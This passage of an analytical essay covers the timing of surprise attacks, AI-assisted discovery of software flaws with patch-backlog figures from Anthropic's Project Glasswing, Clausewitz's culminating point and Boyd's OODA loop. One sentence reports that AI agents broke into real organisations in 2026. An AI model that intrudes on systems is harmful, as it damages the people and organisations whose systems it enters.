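| 4 | 5.43 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 2.37 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.33 |

The durable secret is worth keeping for a three or better. The owner of the other secret should use it at once, even on a one, because it will probably be gone next year whether or not he uses it.

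High persistence favours waiting because an unused secret will probably still work later. Low stealth also favours waiting, since each use will probably destroy the secret and should therefore achieve something important. If stealth is high, the owner can use the secret on a minor occasion and probably still have it for a major one. Rare, very high stakes also favour waiting. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the owner of the durable secret does best by waiting for one of the top three faces, rather than one of the top four as before.

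Nobody can measure P and S precisely for a real secret, so it matters how much a wrong guess reduces the payoff. In the first column, the owner who always acts at once gets 5.47, only 5 per cent below the best result, while the one who waits for a six gets about half. In this example, waiting too long loses more than acting too soon. With the steeper payoffs, acting at once gets about 19 per cent less than the best result.

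The model also implies that potential victims can learn little about what an opponent can do from its behaviour on ordinary occasions, because it may be saving its best surprises for important ones. Axelrod thought leaders would tend to be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes became large. He suggested writing some treaties in stages of roughly equal importance, such as a withdrawal in steps, so that no stage is worth saving a betrayal for.

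### Stuxnet

Axelrod and Iliev's first test case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of its 5,000 centrifuges. The worm relied on four *zero-day exploits*, which are ways to use software flaws still unknown to the software's makers. They infer that the worm's persistence was low, since losing one exploit could have disabled it. Its stealth was good, because it sped up some centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without wrecking them, and it stopped the control panel from showing the change. It went undetected for 17 months.

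Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. But Axelrod and Iliev chose these values after they knew the outcome, and the low value for persistence is doubtful. They also report that people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws in the web browsers Firefox and Chrome over three years. If flaws of that kind disappeared only through rediscovery, the probability that all four would survive a year would be 93 to 96 per cent.

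The attackers had another reason to hurry. Delaying Iran's programme was worth far more before Iran could build a bomb than afterwards, so they could expect the stakes to fall. The model omits this reason because the stakes in it come from the same distribution every year.

Stuxnet's planners may also have misjudged how much they would gain. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that the worm delayed Iran's uranium enrichment by about six months. It then escaped from Natanz and became public, which weakened the precedent against sabotaging industry by computer and alerted operators of power stations and factories elsewhere to the threat.

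### The double agents

During the Second World War, Britain ran a group of double agents whom Germany believed to be its own spies. Any large lie might have exposed them, so their controllers had them send mostly true information that was harmless or arrived too late to be useful, and saved the major deception for the invasion of France. Axelrod drew on a later account by J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian who chaired the committee in charge of the agents.

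After the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, the agents had to persuade the Germans that the main attack was still to come, near Calais. On 9 June Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, sent a long message saying so. The Germans kept strong forces near Calais for weeks. Garbo's message was only one reason. The Allies had also invented an army in south-east England, with radio traffic and dummy equipment.

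According to the model, the controllers were right to wait, because their secret had low stealth and one enormous occasion to use it lay ahead. But the secret's persistence depended partly on what they did in the meantime, since an agent who sent nothing useful for two years would have lost the Germans' trust. The true reports were what the British gave up in order to wait, like the dollars in Axelrod's first game. Even so, they couldn't count on the secret lasting. At the end of April 1944 German agents abducted Johann Jebsen, an intelligence officer who knew that at least one of the spies was working for the British, though he doesn't seem to have told his captors.

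Garbo also kept Germany's trust after the great lie. Germany awarded him the Iron Cross that summer, and British controllers later used double agents to mislead the Germans about where their flying bombs were landing. This doesn't prove that the controllers could safely have told big lies earlier, because several in a row might have exposed the agents even though one did not.

Some reported sacrifices may also never have happened. Axelrod points out that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn both dispute the story that the British let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry in 1940 rather than reveal that they were reading German codes.

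### Window

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* reports that the RAF held back Window, metal strips dropped to confuse radar, for more than a year before using it. In a memoir reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, Sir Arthur Harris recalled urging its use for many months before the Air Ministry accepted the risk that Germany would use the same weapon against British defences.

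Bomber Command first used Window on the night of 24–25 July 1943, against Hamburg. According to HistoryNet, it planned to send 792 bombers. The Allies lost 12 aircraft, when the History Learning Site says they could have expected to lose 6 per cent, or about 48.

The Germans recovered by relying less on radar. In the Wild Boar method, fighters gathered over the target and looked for bombers against the light of fires and searchlights. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the official history of the Canadian air force, quotes a radar operator who flew this way over Berlin in late August as saying, "Radar had nothing to do with our success that night." He thought a new crew would have accepted the method more willingly than his own, which was set in its ways. A week later, German aircraft also dropped white parachute flares above the bombers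 to make them easier to see.

| Raid, 1943 | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, expected without Window | 6% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July, first use of Window | 1.5% |
| Peenemünde, 17–18 August | nearly 7% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3–4 September | 6.3% |

On these figures, the Germans took between three and a half and six weeks to respond. The raids aren't strictly comparable, because Bomber Command attacked Peenemünde in moonlight, and Berlin was farther away and better defended than Hamburg. Of the 47 bombers lost on 31 August, 17 were Stirlings, an outdated type that lost 16 per cent of its number, while the rest of the force lost just under 6 per cent. The Germans responded quickly because they had begun trying out Wild Boar a few weeks before Hamburg. They needed months longer to get a night-fighter radar that worked despite Window.

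Window kept some of its value afterwards. According to the Canadian history, the bombers that strayed outside the cloud of strips over Berlin suffered most, so the cloud was still protecting the others.

Whether Britain waited too long depends partly on the risk that the victim will copy the surprise, which the model leaves out. In 1942 the Luftwaffe could still have used such strips to attack British cities. By July 1943 it had far fewer bombers in the west, while Bomber Command was sending much larger forces to Germany. Britain could therefore expect less damage from German copying and more benefit from using the strips itself, which is a better reason for delay than the hope that an important occasion would arise.

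But secrecy protected the British less than they supposed, because German engineers had already invented the same strips, which they called Düppel. Their superiors had suppressed the work because they also feared that the enemy would copy it. The British lost bombers by waiting, though nobody can say how many, because Window would have worked at its best for only one stretch of weeks, whenever they introduced it.

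### Surprises that work again

A surprise stops working only if the victim learns from it and then acts. In May 1940 the German army attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French had defended lightly because they thought it unsuitable for a large armoured force. In December 1944 it attacked there again, this time against a thinly held American line. The second offensive also achieved surprise, although it failed within weeks.

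Cutting off rare earth exports, which Axelrod and Iliev cite as a surprise that China wasted too early, has since worked a second time. In September 2010, during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had arrested, China abruptly stopped exporting these metals, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used a highly persistent weapon in a minor quarrel and could not coerce anyone that way again.

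In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, carmakers on several continents had halted some production. Everyone had noticed the first embargo, but buyers still lacked another supplier. China refined around nine-tenths of the world's supply, because competing with it was slow and expensive and buyers had kept choosing the cheaper product.

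"Stealth" is therefore a misleading name for S, which measures whether a secret or a weapon survives its use for any reason. S is higher when an attack is well concealed, but also when the victim sees the attack and fails to repair the weakness. Axelrod and Iliev recognise this in their discussion of Chinese computer espionage. Victims often discovered the espionage, but it continued because many of them had not patched publicly known flaws.

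### Software flaws now that AI can find them

In 2014, the persistence of an unknown software flaw seemed close to 1. Axelrod and Iliev expected it to fall if more people searched for flaws, because someone else would be more likely to find the same flaw and report it. AI has since greatly increased the amount of searching.

Some of the best evidence comes from Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. In *Significant raise of reports*, the developer Willy Tarreau (posting as wtarreau, 2026) recalled that its security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, and most were correct. Duplicate reports of bugs from different people were also arriving daily, which he said had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" (Slashdot, *Linus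 Torvalds*). He also said that bugs detected by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Tom's Hardware).

These are developers' impressions, and nobody seems to have published a new rediscovery rate to compare with the old 3 to 5 per cent. They also concern flaws that widely available tools can find, and a flaw that only an unusual method reveals may last as long as ever.

People are finding software flaws faster than they are fixing them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave about fifty partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month they had found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions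 before.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has fared worse. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in this software. The May figures below come from a copy of that count that Coopersmith (2026) posted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
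|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The true increase in reports may be larger because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the November total leaves out many duplicates that earlier totals included. The reports are drawn from a longer list of 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which no outside firm has checked.

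In May Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down. The first explanation was much weaker by November. Anthropic also said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, when maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slow cases and is too low.

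Outsiders have found it hard to check these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's headline count of 421 patched flaws with its detailed ledger, which listed 202. Among flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If other models are as good, more people can find the same flaws, and persistence should be falling faster than Anthropic's own work would imply. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

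### What attackers and defenders should expect

In the die example, suppose stealth stays at 0.3 while persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The best threshold drops from 3 to 1, and the secret's value falls from 5.45 to 4.79. An owner who always acts at once gets 4.79 in both cases, because he never saves the secret for later. Falling persistence therefore hurts an intelligence agency saving flaws for a crisis more than a thief who steals card numbers every day.

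AI can also help attackers find new flaws to replace those they use, so each flaw is less worth saving. Both effects make attackers more likely to use a flaw early and on a minor occasion. Defenders should expect more attacks in peacetime and, if stockpiled flaws really are losing their value, fewer surprise attacks using saved flaws in a war.

Attackers were already fast before the flood of reports. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, estimates that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a patch was available. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security software, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Kutscher doesn't regard AI as the direct cause of the 2025 breaches, so these figures are a baseline for measuring AI's effect. In 2026, AI agents themselves broke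 into real organisations.

Kutscher reports that spies who got into a network in 2025 still typically went unnoticed for 122 days, and that one kind of malware, hidden in network equipment that security software rarely watches, lasted nearly 400 days. An attacker whose access lasts that long has less reason to save it for an important occasion.

Until somebody repairs it, a flaw that ten researchers have found is no safer for defenders than a secret one. It may be more dangerous, because one of the next ten people to find it may be a criminal. How soon a flaw is repaired depends heavily on who owns the code. Companies using another Anthropic tool on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. A patch protects only the machines that install it. Attackers can compare the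 old version with the new one to see what the maker repaired, so a company that takes a month to update gives them a month to use the flaw.

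## Recognising when an offensive should stop

When a surprise works, the attacker has to decide how far to follow it up. Stopping early may let a beaten enemy recover, but going on may take the army past what Clausewitz called the culminating point, where it is too weak to hold what it has won. Clausewitz mainly had in mind an army invading another country, and Luttwak later extended the idea to all conflict.

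### The attack and the victory

In Book VII of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that an attacker loses soldiers to gain territory that he hopes to keep or trade when the two sides make peace. A few attacks lead straight to peace, but most reach a point where the army has just enough strength left to defend itself and wait. Clausewitz calls this the culminating point of the attack. An army that goes past it can expect a counterattack much stronger than its own original attack.

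He also wrote an essay on the culminating point of victory. According to the group blog Chicago Boyz, his editors found it among his papers and added it to the book as chapter 22. The two ideas overlap, but an attack has culminated when the army can no longer hold its ground, whereas a victory has culminated when further success no longer makes the winner stronger, once we count the enemy's morale and the behaviour of other states. Even when an army is safe and well supplied, its next victory can harm its government by bringing a new enemy into the war.

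The table combines his lists from chapters 4 and 22.

| What strengthens an advancing army | What weakens it |
|---|---|
| The enemy usually loses more men | It loses men to battle and sickness |
| The enemy loses depots, stores and bridges | It has to besiege or watch fortresses |
| The enemy loses provinces that supplied recruits | It has to occupy hostile country and guard its supply line |
| The attacker can live off those provinces | Its replacements have farther to come |
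| The enemy's administration breaks down | Its own allies may leave |
| The enemy's allies may change sides | Other states may come to the enemy's aid |
| The enemy may lose heart | The enemy may fight harder while the winner relaxes |

An attacker's gains and losses take effect at different speeds. Captured provinces help him slowly and indirectly, whereas a fortress near his supply line immediately forces him to divert at least twice as many soldiers as it has in its garrison. This is one reason Clausewitz expected most advances to reduce the attacker's advantage.

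He also had a rule of thumb for the political effects. When a large state with small allies is losing, the allies usually desert it, so the winner gains strength with every blow. When the loser is small, protectors are more likely to appear once its existence is in danger, and they may even include states that helped get it into trouble.

Stopping an offensive is hard, partly because an attacker who halts deep in enemy territory lacks most of a defender's usual advantages. A defender normally has prepared positions, a friendly population and the benefit of waiting, while the halted attacker has little more than the use of the ground. Clausewitz adds that an army with momentum can pass the culminating point without noticing, as a horse pulling a load uphill may find it easier to keep going than to stop.

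### A worked example

Suppose an attacker starts with 300,000 soldiers and loses 10,000 for every 50 km he advances. The defender starts with 150,000 and gains 5,000 over the same distance. The attacker's initial lead of 150,000 therefore shrinks by 15,000 every 50 km and disappears at 500 km.

| Distance | Attacker | Defender | Attacker's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 300,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
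| 200 km | 260,000 | 170,000 | 90,000 |
| 400 km | 220,000 | 190,000 | 30,000 |
| 500 km | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 700 km | 160,000 | 220,000 | −60,000 |

If the objective is a city 400 km away, the attacker arrives with 30,000 more soldiers than the defender and can probably hold it. If the city is 700 km away, he may still enter it, but he will be outnumbered by 60,000 at the end of a long supply line. To arrive there with a lead of 30,000, he would have to start with 390,000 soldiers.

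The estimate is sensitive to errors in the two rates. If both turn out to be 50% higher, the two sides are equal at 333 km, and the attacker reaches the nearer city with 30,000 fewer soldiers than the defender. Equal numbers are also only a rough stand-in for the culminating point, because 200,000 soldiers can hold off a larger force if they are in good positions but not if they are hungry.

### Napoleon in Russia, 1812

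Clausewitz, who served on the Russian side, writes in *Campaign of 1812 in Russia* that Napoleon started the war with 439,000 men against 180,000 in the Russian first line. About 300,000 of the invaders headed for Moscow, nearly 900 km from the border, and 120,000 Russians opposed them. History of War's *Napoleon's Russian Campaign of 1812* puts the invading army at over 600,000, probably because it includes troops who followed later.

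Napoleon's army was in trouble within days. He reached Vilna, about 100 km in, on 29 June and stayed for over two weeks. The army was short of food, and eight days of cold rain had left many men sick or straggling. He halted again at Vitebsk, about 400 km in. By the battle of Borodino on 7 September, some 750 km from the border, he had about 130,000 men against roughly 120,000 Russian regulars. His lead had shrunk from 180,000 men to about 10,000 before any snow fell.

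Napoleon was also losing his advantage on the flanks. In the south, 51,000 Austrians and Saxons had faced 35,000 Russians, until peace with the Ottoman Empire freed another 35,000 Russians to arrive from Moldavia. In the north, according to Clausewitz, the Russian general Wittgenstein's army grew from 30,000 men to 50,000.

Napoleon entered Moscow on 14 September with about 100,000 men, waited five weeks for an offer of peace and then retreated. History of War reports that only 93,000 men from the whole invading force were still alive and with the army by the start of 1813.

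Napoleon could have known that he was running out of men, since he had his own strength returns and had already halted twice, but he could not learn from the returns whether Tsar Alexander would negotiate. Austria had agreed to an armistice within days of its defeat at Austerlitz in 1805, so it wasn't absurd to hope that Alexander would too. But Clausewitz argues that Moscow was worth nothing to Napoleon unless it brought peace, and that he needed to destroy the Russian army to be reasonably sure of getting it. The two main Russian armies had escaped him and joined at Smolensk in early August, so he knew, while still about 370 km from Moscow, that he had missed his best chance to destroy them separately.

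### Germany in the Soviet Union, 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with about three million of its own soldiers and additional allied contingents. Its supply officers had estimated that they could support the army for about 500 km beyond the border, roughly half of the 1,000 km to Moscow. The plan assumed that the army would defeat the Red Army within those 500 km.

By late November the German army had recorded about 743,000 casualties in the east, nearly a quarter of its average strength there. Its leading units were about 30 km from Moscow when the Soviets counterattacked on 5 December. Over the winter the Soviets drove the Germans back 100 to 250 km.

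The German high command had warning almost four months before the counterattack. On 11 August Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, noted in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. In terms of the worked example, the defender was gaining strength much faster than the Germans had planned for.

The Germans failed to notice the reserve that Stalin had assembled near Moscow. In early December their intelligence staff still judged the Red Army incapable of a large offensive without substantial reinforcement. Fedor von Bock, who commanded the drive on the city, also remembered the battle of the Marne in 1914, where many German officers believed their side had given up too soon. He knew his army was nearly exhausted, but thought the enemy might be closer to collapse.

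### The UN advance in Korea, 1950

In Korea the balance changed almost all at once. After American troops landed at Inchon in September 1950, the North Korean army collapsed. UN forces under General Douglas MacArthur crossed the 38th parallel, the prewar boundary between the two Koreas, and advanced toward the Yalu river on the Chinese border, roughly 220 to 420 km farther north.

On 24 November MacArthur launched what he expected to be the last offensive of the war. His intelligence staff estimated that 40,000 to 71,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea, but there were about 300,000. The UN had over 400,000 ground troops, including supply units and soldiers hunting guerrillas far to the south. By mid-January the front was about 300 km south of where the main attack had started, and the UN had lost Seoul again.

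This fits Clausewitz's rule about small states and their protectors better than it fits an account of an exhausted army. Suppose that, in the worked example, a third state sends the defender 100,000 soldiers when the attacker has advanced 300 km. The attacker goes from 60,000 soldiers ahead to 40,000 behind, and he could not have predicted this from his own casualty reports.

MacArthur did have other warnings. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. In late October and early November, Chinese units inflicted heavy losses on American and South Korean forces before withdrawing into the hills. A commander could have known that China was likely to fight, but could not easily have known on what scale. One commenter on Chicago Boyz's *Carl von Clausewitz, On War, Book VII, Chapters 5 and 22* adds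 that hardly anyone expected the Chinese to fight so well, given their record over the previous century.

The shape of the peninsula was another warning sign. It is only about 160 km wide between the Pyongyang area and the port of Wonsan, but it broadens towards the Yalu, so the same number of soldiers had to cover a much longer front. The commenter thinks MacArthur should have stopped at the narrow part, where the Chinese would have had to attack a continuous line backed by artillery and aircraft.

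Chicago Boyz identifies three offensives within a year in Korea that went too far: the North Korean drive south to Pusan, the UN advance towards the Yalu, and the Chinese advance south of Seoul. The UN and the Chinese had each just seen an opponent make the same mistake.

### How the US Army turned the idea into a planning tool

In 1986 the US Army put the culminating point into FM 100-5, its main manual on how to fight, as one of three central concepts for designing a campaign. *A Foundation for Operational Planning* (1987), a monograph by an Army major, describes the manual as introducing classical military theory into then-current doctrine. The manual defined the culminating point as the point where the attacker's strength "no longer significantly exceeds that of the defender". *The Culminating Point and U.S. Army Tactical Doctrine* (Flanigan, 1991) quotes the manual's advice that an attacker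 should take decisive objectives before that point, and that a defender should hurry the attacker towards it, recognise when it arrives and be ready to strike back.

Planners could now make a calculation like the one above before an offensive began, and choose a nearer objective or schedule a halt if the result was unfavourable. A halt can move the culminating point farther away if the attacker uses it to bring up supplies faster than the defender recovers. Flynn (1993), in *Climax or Conclusion*, objects that the manual confused such a pause with culmination itself. The manual's example of an army that had culminated was General George Patton's, whose advance across France in 1944 stalled for lack of supplies. Flynn follows the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that Eisenhower had deliberately halted to prepare a new offensive. Flanigan points out that some of Patton's leading units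 did run out of fuel in front of the enemy. Both can be right, because a battalion can be stranded while its army is only pausing.

Flanigan also notes that a force can culminate without enemy action, by running short of fuel, ammunition or sleep. His example is the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980, in which the Iranians played no part. He found that the Army's manuals for smaller units did not deal with the idea adequately, so officers at that level had little guidance on how to apply a concept their superiors called essential.

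The June 1993 edition of the US Army's *FM 100-5* kept the culminating point among its concepts of campaign design and extended it to defenders. It defined a defender's culminating point as the point at which he could no longer counterattack or defend successfully. Flynn complains that all six of the manual's examples were still offensives, so they didn't show readers what a defender's culmination looked like.

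A deeper confusion concerned the defender's culminating point. For Clausewitz, a defender reaches it when he has nothing more to gain by waiting and has to act. He may then be as strong as he will ever be and about to attack. In the 1993 manual, a defender at that point is close to defeat.

### Knowing the point in advance

Historians usually identify a culminating point after the counterattack has happened. They can then say that an army went too far if it pushed on and lost, or that it had not yet reached the limit if it won. The 1986 definition makes it even easier to explain either result this way, because it exempts any offensive that is "strategically decisive". Luttwak's "unless" makes his thesis harder to disprove for the same reason.

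Clausewitz wrote that a general deciding when to stop an offensive has to guess whether the enemy's army will harden or crumble after the first blow, and whether other powers will be frightened or roused. He thought most generals stop too soon because they feel the danger and the responsibility, while the bold often go too far.

The idea is still useful if the commander writes down his estimates before he advances and checks them on the way. Halder's count of divisions was a check of this kind, and the plan failed it. According to a passage of *On War* reproduced by Bibliomania, another sign is having to spread forces left and right to protect the rear. An attacker who has to do this has most probably reached his culminating point.

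### Winning before the limit

The German attack on France in May 1940 looked overextended for much of its course. Tanks that had crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May reached the Channel a week later, nearly 250 km away, with a long exposed flank and most of the infantry still marching behind them. German commanders were nervous enough to halt the tanks outside Dunkirk on 24 May, and over 330,000 Allied soldiers then escaped by sea. But the Germans had moved too fast for the French to exploit the exposed flank, and France signed an armistice on 22 June, six weeks after the attack began.

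Clausewitz accepted that the enemy may fall before the attacker's superiority runs out. If using the last of that superiority would defeat the enemy, he thought it would be a mistake not to use it. He thought such cases were rare, and said that among civilised nations they had appeared only with Napoleon.

The culminating point, then, is no reason for an attacker who can win in one blow to hold back. The decision depends on how likely the blow is to finish the opponent and how bad the attacker's position will be if it doesn't. Suppose that complete victory is worth 100, stopping with the present gains is worth 40, and being thrown back is worth −50. If p is the chance that the next advance brings complete victory, going on is worth 100p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 40 only when p is above 60 per cent. If the attacker would lose only his present gains in a failed advance, leaving him with 0,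 any chance above 40 per cent would be enough.

An attacker can estimate its own losses much more easily than it can predict the opponent's collapse. Napoleon had seen Austria give in quickly, and Hitler had seen France do the same. Each then expected Russia to give in quickly too.

A single blow also defeats only the opponent it hits. Germany's attack on France succeeded before it reached its culminating point, but Britain fought on, and the victory alarmed the United States, which had far more industry than Germany and was beyond its reach. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent.

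## Acting faster than the opponent can decide

John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who took up military history after leaving the air force in 1975, thought tempo explained many victories, including Germany's over France in 1940. He argued that a side can win by changing the situation faster than its opponent can make sense of it. The opponent may find a good response to each move and still lose, because the situation has changed by the time he acts.

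### Boyd's loop

Boyd published very little and spread his ideas through briefings. The main one, *Patterns of Conflict*, opens with a puzzle from the 1970s, when he was comparing two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and YF-17. In *Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a 1989 lecture to Marine officers, Boyd says he had the owners of several computer simulations predict which aircraft would fight better, then checked their predictions against test flights and found that some were wrong. Designers had assumed that a pilot always wants to gain or keep energy, meaning height and speed. But the test pilots also gave up energy, for example by turning so hard that a pursuer shot past them, and then quickly regained it.

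Boyd called these abrupt changes "fast transients", a term that *Fast transients?* (2010) traces to his August 1976 briefing on air combat. He then extended the idea to conflict in general. Everyone in a contest observes what is happening, orients by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. They then observe the result and start again. This cycle is the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop.

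Getting "inside" an opponent's loop means changing the situation before he has finished responding to the last change. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his slides, Boyd (2018) expected this to make the opponent overreact to some things and underreact to others, until his forces fell into disorder. He told the Marines to imagine a boss who hands out a second urgent task before they have finished the first, and then a third.

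A side only has to be faster than its opponent, so it can either speed up or slow the opponent down with deception and ambiguity. Boyd thought the guerrillas in Vietnam had operated slowly but still at a faster tempo than the Americans, who were too disoriented to keep up.

### Six-hour replies to four-hour situations

Suppose an attacker changes the situation every four hours, and the defender needs six hours to observe it, choose a reply and carry it out. The defender starts each new reply as soon as he finishes the last.

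| Defender starts at hour | Situation he sees | Reply takes effect at hour | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st | 6 | 2nd |
| 6 | 2nd | 12 | 4th |
| 12 | 4th | 18 | 5th |
| 18 | 5th | 24 | 7th |

Each of the defender's replies takes effect after the situation it was meant for has ended, but he never falls more than two situations behind, because he looks at the current situation before starting each reply. He would fall steadily further behind only if he answered every change in order. His tenth reply would then take effect at hour 60, twenty hours after the tenth situation had ended.

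If the defender can cut his response time to three hours, and notices each change at once, his reply will suit the situation for the last hour of every four. He can also guess the next situation, or choose a reply that suits several, such as keeping a reserve at a crossroads well behind the front. The illustration assumes that each change makes the previous reply useless, which is rarely completely true.

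### Why orientation comes first

Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the loop, because a person's picture of events determines what he looks for and which choices occur to him. Upbringing, culture and past experience shape that picture. In 1940 French commanders expected the Germans to pause at the Meuse and bring up artillery, as an army would have done in the previous war. Deciding faster wouldn't have helped them while they believed that, because they would still have issued the wrong orders.

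For the same reason, Boyd objected when the American military asked for more sensors and computers in response to failures such as the 1980 Iran hostage rescue attempt. He preferred that people train together in many different situations until they understood one another without long orders. He warned in his slides that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and finally chaos.

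Some critics object that there is no loop, since armies observe all the time and make big decisions only occasionally. That is a fair complaint about the simple circle most people draw, but Boyd's last version, which Air University's *Errata* reproduces, has feedback between the stages and a path straight from orientation to action. An experienced pilot can therefore respond to a familiar threat without making a separate decision.

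The emphasis on orientation improves the theory but makes it harder to test. The essay *Speed versus Quickness* imagines a side, A, that understands how its opponent, B, sees events. B completes its loops faster, but A controls the pace of the fight, so the essay concludes that Boyd would have called A's loop the quicker one. If whoever controls events counts as quicker, the winner will nearly always turn out to have been quicker. As with Luttwak's thesis, a fair test requires a forecast made beforehand, in this case of each side's response time in minutes or hours.

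### Sabres and MiGs over Korea

Boyd's best-known example was the air war in Korea between the American F-86 Sabre and the Soviet-built MiG-15. The MiG climbed and accelerated better, but American pilots were supposed to have shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre they lost. The 163rd Attack Wing's *North American F-86 Sabre (Day-Fighter A, E and F Models)* still gives the traditional totals of 792 MiGs and 76 Sabres.

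Boyd explained the result with his loop. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a better view, which improved his observation and orientation. The plane's hydraulic controls worked like power steering, so he could switch from one turn to another before the MiG could follow. Boyd also mentioned better training, but did not think it could account for such a lopsided score.

The 10-to-1 ratio was almost certainly wrong. Robinson had accepted it in his own book on Boyd, but his *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* compares it with later estimates by the historians Kenneth Werrell, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson, and Thomas Cleaver. *Trends in Air-to-Air Combat*, a study by the Washington think tank CSBA, checks claims against recorded losses for the first months of jet combat, when each side believed it was winning easily. Sabre pilots claimed 45 Soviet MiGs when the Soviets had lost 19, and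 Soviet pilots claimed 37 Sabres when the Americans had lost 14.

| Estimate | MiGs covered | MiGs lost per Sabre |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional claim | All, whole war | 10 |
| Werrell | All, whole war | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson | All, whole war | 5.8 |
| Dildy and Thompson | Two elite Soviet divisions | 1.4 |
| Dildy and Thompson | All other units | 9.1 |
| Cleaver | All, whole war | 1.1 to 1.5 |
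| CSBA | Soviet, December 1950 to July 1951 | 1.4 |

Historians haven't settled on a new figure. Michael Hankins, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, said in Air & Space Magazine's *The F-86 Sabre, Hero of the Early Jet Age* that five or six to one was reasonable. The Sabres probably came out ahead, but that doesn't show that faster decision loops were the reason. Robinson reports that a design fault sent some MiGs into a spin at high speed. Between January and August 1952, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses during take-off or landing, when Sabres waiting near their airfields attacked them.

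The two middle rows, by Dildy and Thompson, weaken Boyd's explanation the most. A better canopy and quicker controls should have helped against good pilots as well as poor ones, yet the Sabres were only slightly ahead of the elite divisions. The comparison is imperfect, because those divisions left in early 1952 and later Sabres had better controls than the early ones. Still, it suggests that experience mattered more than the features Boyd picked out. He could have answered, correctly, that experience is part of orientation, but that point supports ordinary advice about training pilots more than it supports a theory about tempo.

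When an army historian questioned the Korean evidence in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the loop had come from the YF-16 and YF-17 tests. Those tests are evidence that quick changes of manoeuvre help in a close turning fight, but many air fights never become one. CSBA cites an air force analysis of 112 engagements in Vietnam, which found that 80 per cent of the aircrew shot down had been unaware of the attack. Their attackers won by surprise, without needing a series of moves that the victims couldn't follow.

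### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after about 100 hours of ground fighting. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, writes that commanders and news presenters attributed the victory to "getting inside the enemy's decision cycle". He adds that Boyd had often visited Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, before the war. Air University Press quotes Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, saying that Boyd "made Desert Storm possible". These remarks come from admirers and concern Boyd's influence on American officers, so they don't establish what defeated Iraq.

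The theory fits part of the campaign. Bombing damaged Iraqi communications, and the main attack came round the western flank, where Iraq had few troops. But the Coalition took more than five months to assemble its forces and then bombed for 38 days before the ground offensive. That gave Iraq plenty of time to respond, though it lacked an air force that could challenge the Coalition's.

Parts of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, did turn in time to fight the flank attack, but they lost heavily for reasons other than slowness. One was that American crews had thermal sights and could hit tanks whose gunners couldn't see them. The short ground war is much weaker evidence for tempo than timestamped Iraqi orders would be if they showed commanders repeatedly moving units against forces that had already gone elsewhere.

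### What faster decisions cannot do

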